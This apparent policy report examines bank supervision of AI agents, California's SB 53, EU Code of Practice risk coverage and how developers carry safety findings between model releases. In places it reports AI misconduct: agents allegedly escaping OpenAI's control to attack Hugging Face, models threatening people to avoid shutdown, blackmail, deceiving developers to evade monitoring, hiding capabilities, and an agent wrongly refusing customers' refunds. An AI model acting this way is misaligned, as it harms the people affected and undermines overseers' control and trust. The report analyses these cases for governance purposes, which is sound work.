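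A randomised trial would provide better evidence. The bank could assign some disputes to the agent and others to staff, then compare how many customers withdrew, how many complained and how many won on appeal. The 2011 guidance doesn't call for such a trial, because credit models don't interact with applicants.

Measuring the outcome in money would make wrong refusals look like an improvement. If the bank would otherwise bear the cost of the refunds, wrongly refusing 300 claims of $84 each a month saves it $25,200. The manager of the disputes department will see lower costs and few overrides, and has little reason to object. Validators may also miss the problem if they look only for losses to the bank. In 2011 the agencies counted damage to a bank's reputation as a model risk, which took unhappy customers into account at least indirectly. But the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that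 its examinations would no longer cover reputational risk.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Two weeks later, Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech that the old guidance had been "vague in its scope and application" for too long. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, compares the old and new guidance.

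| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only a complex one, which leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets of more than $30 billion |
| Review | At least once a year for every model | Depends on the model and its use |
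| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Overrides | Banks should analyse them | Not discussed |

The agencies now organise oversight around *materiality*, which combines how much a bank's decisions depend on a model with how important the model's purpose is. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. The Federal Reserve suggests portfolio size as one way to measure how much depends on a model. The dispute agent deals with 10,000 customers a month, but the sums are small, so it would look minor on that measure even if the guidance covered it.

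The agencies explained the exclusion in a footnote, calling generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. So the bank still has to control its dispute agent, but it has to work out how on its own.

Excluding AI agents from the guidance has limited legal effect because the guidance isn't enforceable. Even a large credit model within its scope could go without an annual review. Examiners can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices, including those involving agents.

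The worksheet in Data Science & Engineering Experts' *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026) shows how easily a change in scope can be missed. The firm treats SR 26-2 as an AI "extension" of SR 11-7 "rather than a replacement for it". But in the cover letter to SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), Federal Reserve officials wrote that the new guidance "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7. The worksheet has rows for bias testing and for validation by an organisationally separate team. Both are sensible, but the new guidance doesn't mention bias and puts less emphasis on organisational separation. A bank might do useful work by filling in these rows for its dispute agent, but its directors could then mistakenly believe that regulators had set a standard for agents and that the bank had met it.

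### The rules that still apply

Consumer protection law applies to the dispute agent whether or not it counts as a model. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, requires a bank to investigate a reported error promptly. The bank generally has 10 business days to reach a decision, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. To show that it complies, the bank would need to check that it actually investigated each claim it refused and that it met the deadlines. The agent's rate of agreement with staff is not evidence of either.

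Federal guidance from 2023 on vendor relationships is also still in effect, and it matters here because the bank rents the language model. According to Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption*, examiners who ask about AI are paying particular attention to outside suppliers.

More specific guidance may come eventually. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

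### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting on its own, published a framework for its examiners with News Release 2026-97 and Bulletin 2026-54, titled OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from a recent executive order, which uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. The term includes ordinary customer service chatbots and doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people.

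The framework's sixteen components cover permitted use, risk classification, human oversight, governance, model risk management, data, privacy, compliance, vendors, resilience, cybersecurity, monitoring, testing, documentation, internal audit and reporting. A large bank already has a department for most of these, which suits the OCC's aim of supplementing existing practices.

Some components fit the dispute agent much better than the 2011 definition does. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent can do, which data and systems it can use, and when a person has to review its actions. For the dispute agent, this could mean a $100 limit on automatic refunds and human review of every refusal involving suspected fraud.

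The OCC also judges risk by the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank gives the system. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. An examiner following this approach need not ask whether the dispute agent produces a quantitative estimate. Morrison Foerster lists customer impact and reversibility among the other factors a bank may consider, so wrongful refusals would count even when they save the bank money.

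The framework is less helpful about what evidence to accept. The OCC treats some model risk principles as potentially instructive and allows banks to adapt them for systems that can give different answers to the same question. It suggests monitoring rare, serious failures as well as average performance. These are good suggestions, but examiners would still have to decide whether a 3% rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable, or what should replace back-testing. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves, and that the document sets no new expectations for them.

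There is a good argument for the OCC's decision not to make AI a separate category of risk. If the dispute agent breaks Regulation E, that is a compliance failure, and the compliance department knows the rule better than an AI committee would. A separate category might also lead other departments to assume that someone else was dealing with the risks from AI.

The drawback is that the combined risk may go unassessed. The OCC notes that its framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate" AI risk. Suppose a bank has three agents, for disputes, fraud alerts and debt collection, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in a million months. If the agents all run on the same language model and a bad update is the main cause of failure, it could be closer to once in a hundred months. Many banks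 may rent that same model, so a bad update could affect all of them at once.

Both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance recommend assessing the combined risk of conventional models, including risk from shared data and methods. A bank may do the same for its agents, and would be wise to. But if it manages one agent under compliance and another under operational risk, examiners have no instruction to ask about their combined risk.

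### Do examiners already have what they need?

Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, acknowledged in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that the recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for AI. He argued that examiners could already use some of their tools to make sure banks' systems operate safely.

Regulators appear to have kept supervising banks' use of AI despite the exclusion. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were increasing their efforts. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks,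 published their own examination questions and risk tiers for AI in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an earlier opinion piece in American Banker, takes the opposing view. It accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models poorly, but says the real danger is that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It points out that agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input and a bad decision can spread, whereas it says SR 11-7 governed individual models. That is a little unfair to the 2011 guidance, which told banks to consider how models interact and to record which models feed into others. The guidance did assume that someone could list those connections in advance, which is harder when agents choose for themselves which tools to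 use.

Some politicians share the concern. Federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

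Harker's case is convincing about what examiners can ask. An examiner doesn't need a new rule to ask a bank how it knows that its agent refuses the right claims, and the OCC's framework, which came out after his article, makes such questions easier to ask. But no federal guidance explains why it is inadequate for the bank to answer that its agent agrees with staff 95% of the time. An examiner who objects to that answer may find it hard to turn the objection into formal criticism unless the bank has broken a law or done something unsafe.

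The agencies could narrow this gap without writing a full set of rules for agents. In their request for information, they could ask banks how often staff reach a different decision from the agent's when they review a random sample of its cases without seeing its answers. Banks that already run this test could report the figure, and the others would have to explain what they rely on instead.

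## Company safety policies turned into legal compliance documents

California had no standard for frontier models, much as American bank examiners have no written standard for judging evidence about an AI agent. The state responded with SB 53, which requires each large developer to write and publish its own standard and penalizes those that break theirs. The major developers had already written safety policies they could publish. SB 53 made those policies legally enforceable, so their exact wording began to matter.

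### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, and to publish the framework on its website, implement it and comply with it. Several subjects concern testing: which thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews both before release, and how it uses outside assessors. Others concern the company itself, such as how it protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

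The act only requires the developer to describe its approach to the ten subjects, and sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it hires them whenever it thinks they would be useful. It would then have to keep that promise, which wouldn't be difficult.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so the developer largely controls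 that decision too.

A large developer is liable under the act if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a reportable incident, or violates its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest in the act's top tier, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

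A developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the act, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if that harm would come from one of three kinds of model behaviour. The model has to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carry out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

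Together, these conditions exclude some cases that most people would call catastrophic. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack factory control systems, directing it at every step, and causes $2 billion in damage. The risk of such an attack appears to fall outside the definition, because the model hasn't helped with a CBRN weapon, acted unsupervised or evaded its user's control. But developers do examine this risk when they test how much a model helps human hackers.

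The act also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than an AI model. A high score on an old dangerous-biology quiz with questions taken from textbooks therefore isn't enough to show a catastrophic risk under the act, because it shows that the model knows what is in the textbooks. The developer would learn more by comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do with a search engine.

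### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is an example of a voluntary policy becoming a compliance document. It names the risks, sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities, and describes how Anthropic applies safeguards, protects model weights, and responds to incidents. SB 53 covers all of these topics, and Anthropic's system cards can also serve as the act's transparency reports. The act's clearest additions are penalties, incident reports to the state, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

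Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document. The company uses the compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and uses the voluntary policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. Keeping the two apart makes sense because, if every ambitious promise created legal liability, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to make fewer.

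Readers may not know which of a company's promises the state can enforce. Suppose a company promised in its voluntary policy to get an outside test before every release, but in its compliance framework promised one only "where appropriate". The company could skip the test without clearly breaking the framework. It still couldn't claim to have run the test, because the act forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

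California might also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a framework. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls the document. A company could avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the commitments that appear only in its voluntary policy.

### The same headings, different risks

The EU's Code of Practice divides the risks differently. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Code's four main categories as harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. The table compares these categories with SB 53's definition and the risks Anthropic lists in its announcement of the compliance framework.

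| Risk | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| A model evading human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | No separate category | Not listed separately |
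| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | No separate category | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No separate category | Yes | Not listed |

The clearest difference between SB 53 and the Code is in how they treat harmful manipulation. Someone could use a model to run thousands of fake accounts that mislead voters before an election. This could seriously damage a democracy without killing anyone or destroying property, so it wouldn't reach SB 53's threshold. The closest crime SB 53 lists is theft by false pretence. A developer with complete SB 53 documentation might therefore have no evidence on a risk that the Code requires it to assess.

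Extortion is the reverse case, because SB 53 names it and the other two lists don't. Tests for loss of control might cover some extortion, such as by checking whether a model threatens an employee who is about to shut it down. They would be less likely to check whether a model told by its user to maximise profit starts blackmailing customers without the user's knowledge.

The cyberattack row is the easiest to misread. All three lists include cyberattacks, but a test of how much a model helps human hackers fits the Code's category much better than SB 53's.

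### Company documents and the Code's draft measures

Companies that sign the Code will want to know how much of it they already do. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. The documents included safety frameworks and the reports released with models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

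This requirement mapping went in the right direction, starting from each new measure and looking for existing practice. It is useful evidence that the drafters weren't asking for anything outlandish. If five companies have already described doing something like a measure, a sixth will find it hard to argue that the measure is impossible.

But five companies out of more than a dozen is less than half, and a different five may match each measure. Each of 15 measures could have quotations from five companies even if no company matched more than half of the measures. A quotation also shows only that a company has written about a practice, not that it follows the practice or that its tests are good enough for the risk.

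Stelling and colleagues state that their comparison isn't meant to indicate legal compliance. A company could still easily misuse it by putting its own quotation beside each measure and presenting the result as a compliance table. The comparison used a draft of the Code, so such a table might not match the final wording.

### What public benchmarks cover

Developers also publish scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can use to compare models. To find out how much of the Code these benchmarks cover, Prandi and colleagues first reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five companies used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and all but Google used HumanEval, a coding test. OpenAI and Anthropic also used BBQ, which tests for social bias, and biosecurity questions from SecureBio. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common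 falsehoods, appeared in documents from OpenAI and Microsoft. None of these last three tests appeared in Google's or Meta's documents.

The researchers then chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions. Five came from their review, including MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA. The sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions that did not appear in the companies' documents. The researchers excluded tests of coding and mathematics as less relevant to safety.

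The researchers sorted the questions using the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label the whole collection. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

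Finally, the researchers decided which capabilities and propensities could contribute to each of the Code's four risks, and added up the questions.

| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of the collection | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
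| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

Public benchmarks neglect manipulation as well as the other risks in the table. The last column shows that only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The percentage for manipulation is high because its row also includes questions that test for false statements or social bias, which make up nearly all the rest.

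Most of the questions about false statements come from MMLU, where the study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A model that gets the date of a treaty wrong isn't manipulating anyone. Prandi and colleagues recognise that this confuses ignorance with making things up, but they still describe manipulation as extensively covered. The 88.2% is also a sum of labels, and one question can have several, so they may have counted some questions more than once.

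The figure for loss of control has the same weakness. Of its 844 questions, 813 come from the category for misalignment with human intentions. The researchers found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which a model can have while still disobeying its user.

The very small counts are also uncertain. If about 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so the comparison with the experts provides little evidence of how well Gemini finds such questions. The researchers reply that the gaps are too large for ordinary labelling errors to explain. That is convincing for the broad result, but I would not rely much on the difference between 17 and 31.

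The study's biggest limitation is its choice of tests. It left out the SecureBio questions, which lowers the CBRN count, although its own review had found that two companies used them. It also left out the specialised and often confidential tests that developers run with outside evaluators, so its results don't show that developers fail to test for loss of control. The results do show that a developer couldn't meet the Code by citing its scores on these six benchmarks, and that filing an MMLU score under "harmful manipulation" would only relabel the score.

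### A dispute over OpenAI's wording

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework requires safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

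OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

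On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depends on its tests of autonomy, whereas on the Midas Project's reading, the high cyber rating was enough by itself to trigger them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, backed by the judgement of experts including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

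How strongly a negative result on a proxy test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how reliably the test detects that capability. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's experts had initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had long-range autonomy, and the proxy tests would detect it 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. After a negative result, there would still be a 17% chance that the model had it. If the tests detected it only half the time, the chance would be 33%. A framework should therefore specify in advance how sure the company has to be that the capability is absent before it leaves the safeguards out.

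The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This is its best argument, because it holds whichever reading is correct. A company that interprets its own rule when it has a model ready to release has an interest in the lenient reading. SB 53 provides a way to change a framework openly, with a published justification. OpenAI should have used that procedure if its statement materially changed the rule, though the act didn't require it to if the statement only explained what the rule had always meant.

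The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported that penalties could run into the millions, but the act limits them to $1 million per violation, so that would take several violations.

The complaint also shows how people outside a company can enforce such a law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper written before the act took effect, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. Because companies can be held liable for breaking their frameworks, they have a reason to write vaguer ones.

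### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's internal rules came up again after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state then sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

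The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. It also alleges that the company assured the public it tested models in secure, monitored environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

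The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, even though the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. One possible reason is that SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, whereas the state also wants a court order restricting what OpenAI does. SB 53 also limits liability to breaches of a framework, and an internal policy on running tests may not be part of one.

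The Hugging Face attack fits the behaviour in SB 53's definition well, since the state describes agents that escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, but its scale fell short. One type of reportable incident under the act requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California officials evidently didn't think the attack qualified.

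Complying with SB 53 wouldn't protect OpenAI from the other claims, because a developer's duties under the act add to its duties under other laws. A company would be wrong to treat its SB 53 framework as a complete account of its legal obligations.

### Does the law preserve good practice or a low standard?

Anthropic defends SB 53 partly by arguing that companies can no longer quietly abandon their safety commitments when models become more capable or competition gets tougher. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks the act requires very little. He described it to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

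Anthropic is right about quiet abandonment, but a company can still abandon a commitment openly. Suppose its framework requires an outside test before each release, and a rival is about to launch a better model. The company can delete the requirement and publish a justification. Having to do this openly gives some protection, because the company would get bad publicity and its employees might object. But that protection covers only what is in the compliance framework, so the act may do nothing to preserve stricter promises that a company keeps in a voluntary policy.

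Johnston's criticism is also largely right, and the bill's history supports it. To meet objections, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. Pho recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator.

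Developers can go beyond the act's requirements, and the act encourages them to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, so it need not freeze companies' practices at a low level. The list of dangers is more firmly fixed. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the act covers, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk. If manipulation or human-directed cyberattacks turn out to be the greater danger, legislators will have to notice that without a required review by the department.

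The choice of definition matters outside California too. Singer and colleagues note in their Carnegie Endowment report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and warn that governments that act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. They also present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of a modest first law, if legislators do revise it.

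In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company wants the act to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including attempts to get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face without requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

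Legislators could also strengthen Anthropic's argument with a small change to the publication deadline. A developer currently has up to 30 days after a material change to publish it. If the developer had to publish the new wording and its reasons 30 days *before* the change took effect, it couldn't rewrite a rule just before a release, and outsiders could object while the old rule still applied.

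## Carrying results forward from one AI model to the next

Under SB 53, each developer decides whether a modified model is different enough to need a new report, and developers face that decision often. Anthropic released five new or upgraded models between 30 June and 9 November 2026, counting versions that differ only in their safeguards as one. Testing each model from scratch would repeat a lot of work, so the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own policies let a developer rely partly on what it learned from an earlier model. Medical device makers do something similar with predicates, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether two models are alike.

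### What the EU Code allows

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets rules for models that pose *systemic risks*, the Code's term for large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

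The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. It sets no expiry date for an old assessment. The rule refers to earlier assessments of the same model, so a company can clearly use the rule for a version of an existing model tuned for customer service, but it is less clear whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a version of Fable 5.1 or a new model.

Appendix 2 of the Code has stricter conditions for comparing different models. The company first needs a *safe reference model*, which has to meet three conditions:

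1. Either the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The company has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and *affordances*, such as the tools it can use. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
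3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model is then a *similarly safe or safer model* if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. These must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
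3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe it has materially increased.

The company also has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. These requirements apply to each risk separately, so a model could be similarly safe on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

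A safe reference model only provides the standard of comparison, so that status doesn't exempt the company from any obligations. A similarly safe or safer model doesn't need an independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. The company still has to identify the new model's risks and run the benchmarks, because it couldn't otherwise show that the model qualifies.

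The exemption from external evaluation removes the people best placed to notice that two models aren't alike. The company makes the comparison and benefits from it. The AI Office can ask for the company's key decisions and the evidence that it followed the Code, so it may discover a bad comparison later.

Like the FDA's rules, the Code allows comparison with some old products that never went through the new assessment. This probably matters less for AI models than for medical devices. Models from before July 2025 are much weaker than today's best, so only a fairly weak new model could score no higher than one of them.

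The Code also seems to prevent the long chains of comparisons found among medical devices. A newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment, but Appendix 2 describes similarly safe models as having had parts of it skipped or reduced. On a strict reading, a model that qualified by comparison can't serve as the reference for another. The Code doesn't state this outright, and a company might argue that it completed the assessment by doing everything the Code required for that model.

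If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped for the newer model. Appendix 2 doesn't require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, though other parts of the Code may require it to act if the risk is no longer acceptable. The full text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also lists a serious incident with a similar model as one of the grounds for reviewing a company's framework early.

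### When companies analyse a model again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some used only internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. Anthropic may analyse similar models together in a Risk Report if it justifies the grouping.

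The policy doesn't define "significantly". Each new system card that includes a public analysis can also raise the baseline that the next model has to exceed, so a series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular schedule limits this problem, because a Risk Report has to cover every public model, however small the improvement. These rules also govern only when Anthropic must publish an analysis. Anthropic tests new models in any case and reports the results in their system cards.

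OpenAI's April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework focused more on how people use a model. It covered new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards didn't address. Its examples included letting customers fine-tune an existing model and releasing the model's weights. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind instead aimed to test its models each time *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

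Either company may have changed its rules since. The two approaches have different weaknesses. A numerical trigger is harder to reinterpret when a release is near, but a sixfold rule would miss a model that became more dangerous because someone gave it new tools. A rule based on judgement can cover that case if the people applying it are willing to delay a release.

### Conclusions that rest on an earlier model

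In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 "as posing very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

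By 1 September, recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain, so its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated alignment risk "low rather than very low". This weakened the July conclusion about Opus 5, even if Opus 5 hadn't changed, because that conclusion relied on another model's rating. A low risk may still be acceptable, so Fable 5 could remain a reference model under the Code. But someone who read only the July card would not know that Anthropic had become less sure of its overall assessment.

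Three weeks later, Anthropic made a more specific comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It considered whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-2. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, partly because Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept the earlier model below the threshold. Readers can see which findings support this conclusion and dispute them. Any error in the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held "with some uncertainty", would carry over to the conclusion about Opus 5.5.

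Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Expert teams worked with it on biology tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. His objection is strong because the estimate rose by almost 80%, and without a stated limit nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a lot.

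Anthropic also compares smaller models with its best one. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 remained low. This reasoning is sound for capabilities, because if thorough tests show that the stronger model can't design a new weapon, a model that is weaker at every relevant task presumably can't either.

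Capability results from a stronger model can set an upper limit for a weaker one, but results about behaviour can't, because a less capable model can be worse behaved. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again found no advance on the company's best models. Yet Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with previous models as one of four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists limitations of this argument, including the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

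### Why equal scores can hide different models

Suppose two models each answer 194 of 200 questions about dangerous biology correctly, a score of 97%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 3.3 points. The models could be equally knowledgeable, but their true rates could also be 96% and 98.5%.

That small difference could matter a great deal on harder questions. At 96%, a model gets 24 answers right for each one it gets wrong, and at 98.5% it gets about 66 right, or 2.7 times as many. If that ratio held on a harder test where the weaker model scored 20%, the stronger one would score about 41%. The ratio might not hold, because harder questions may call for a skill that only one of the models has, and then the gap would be wider still.

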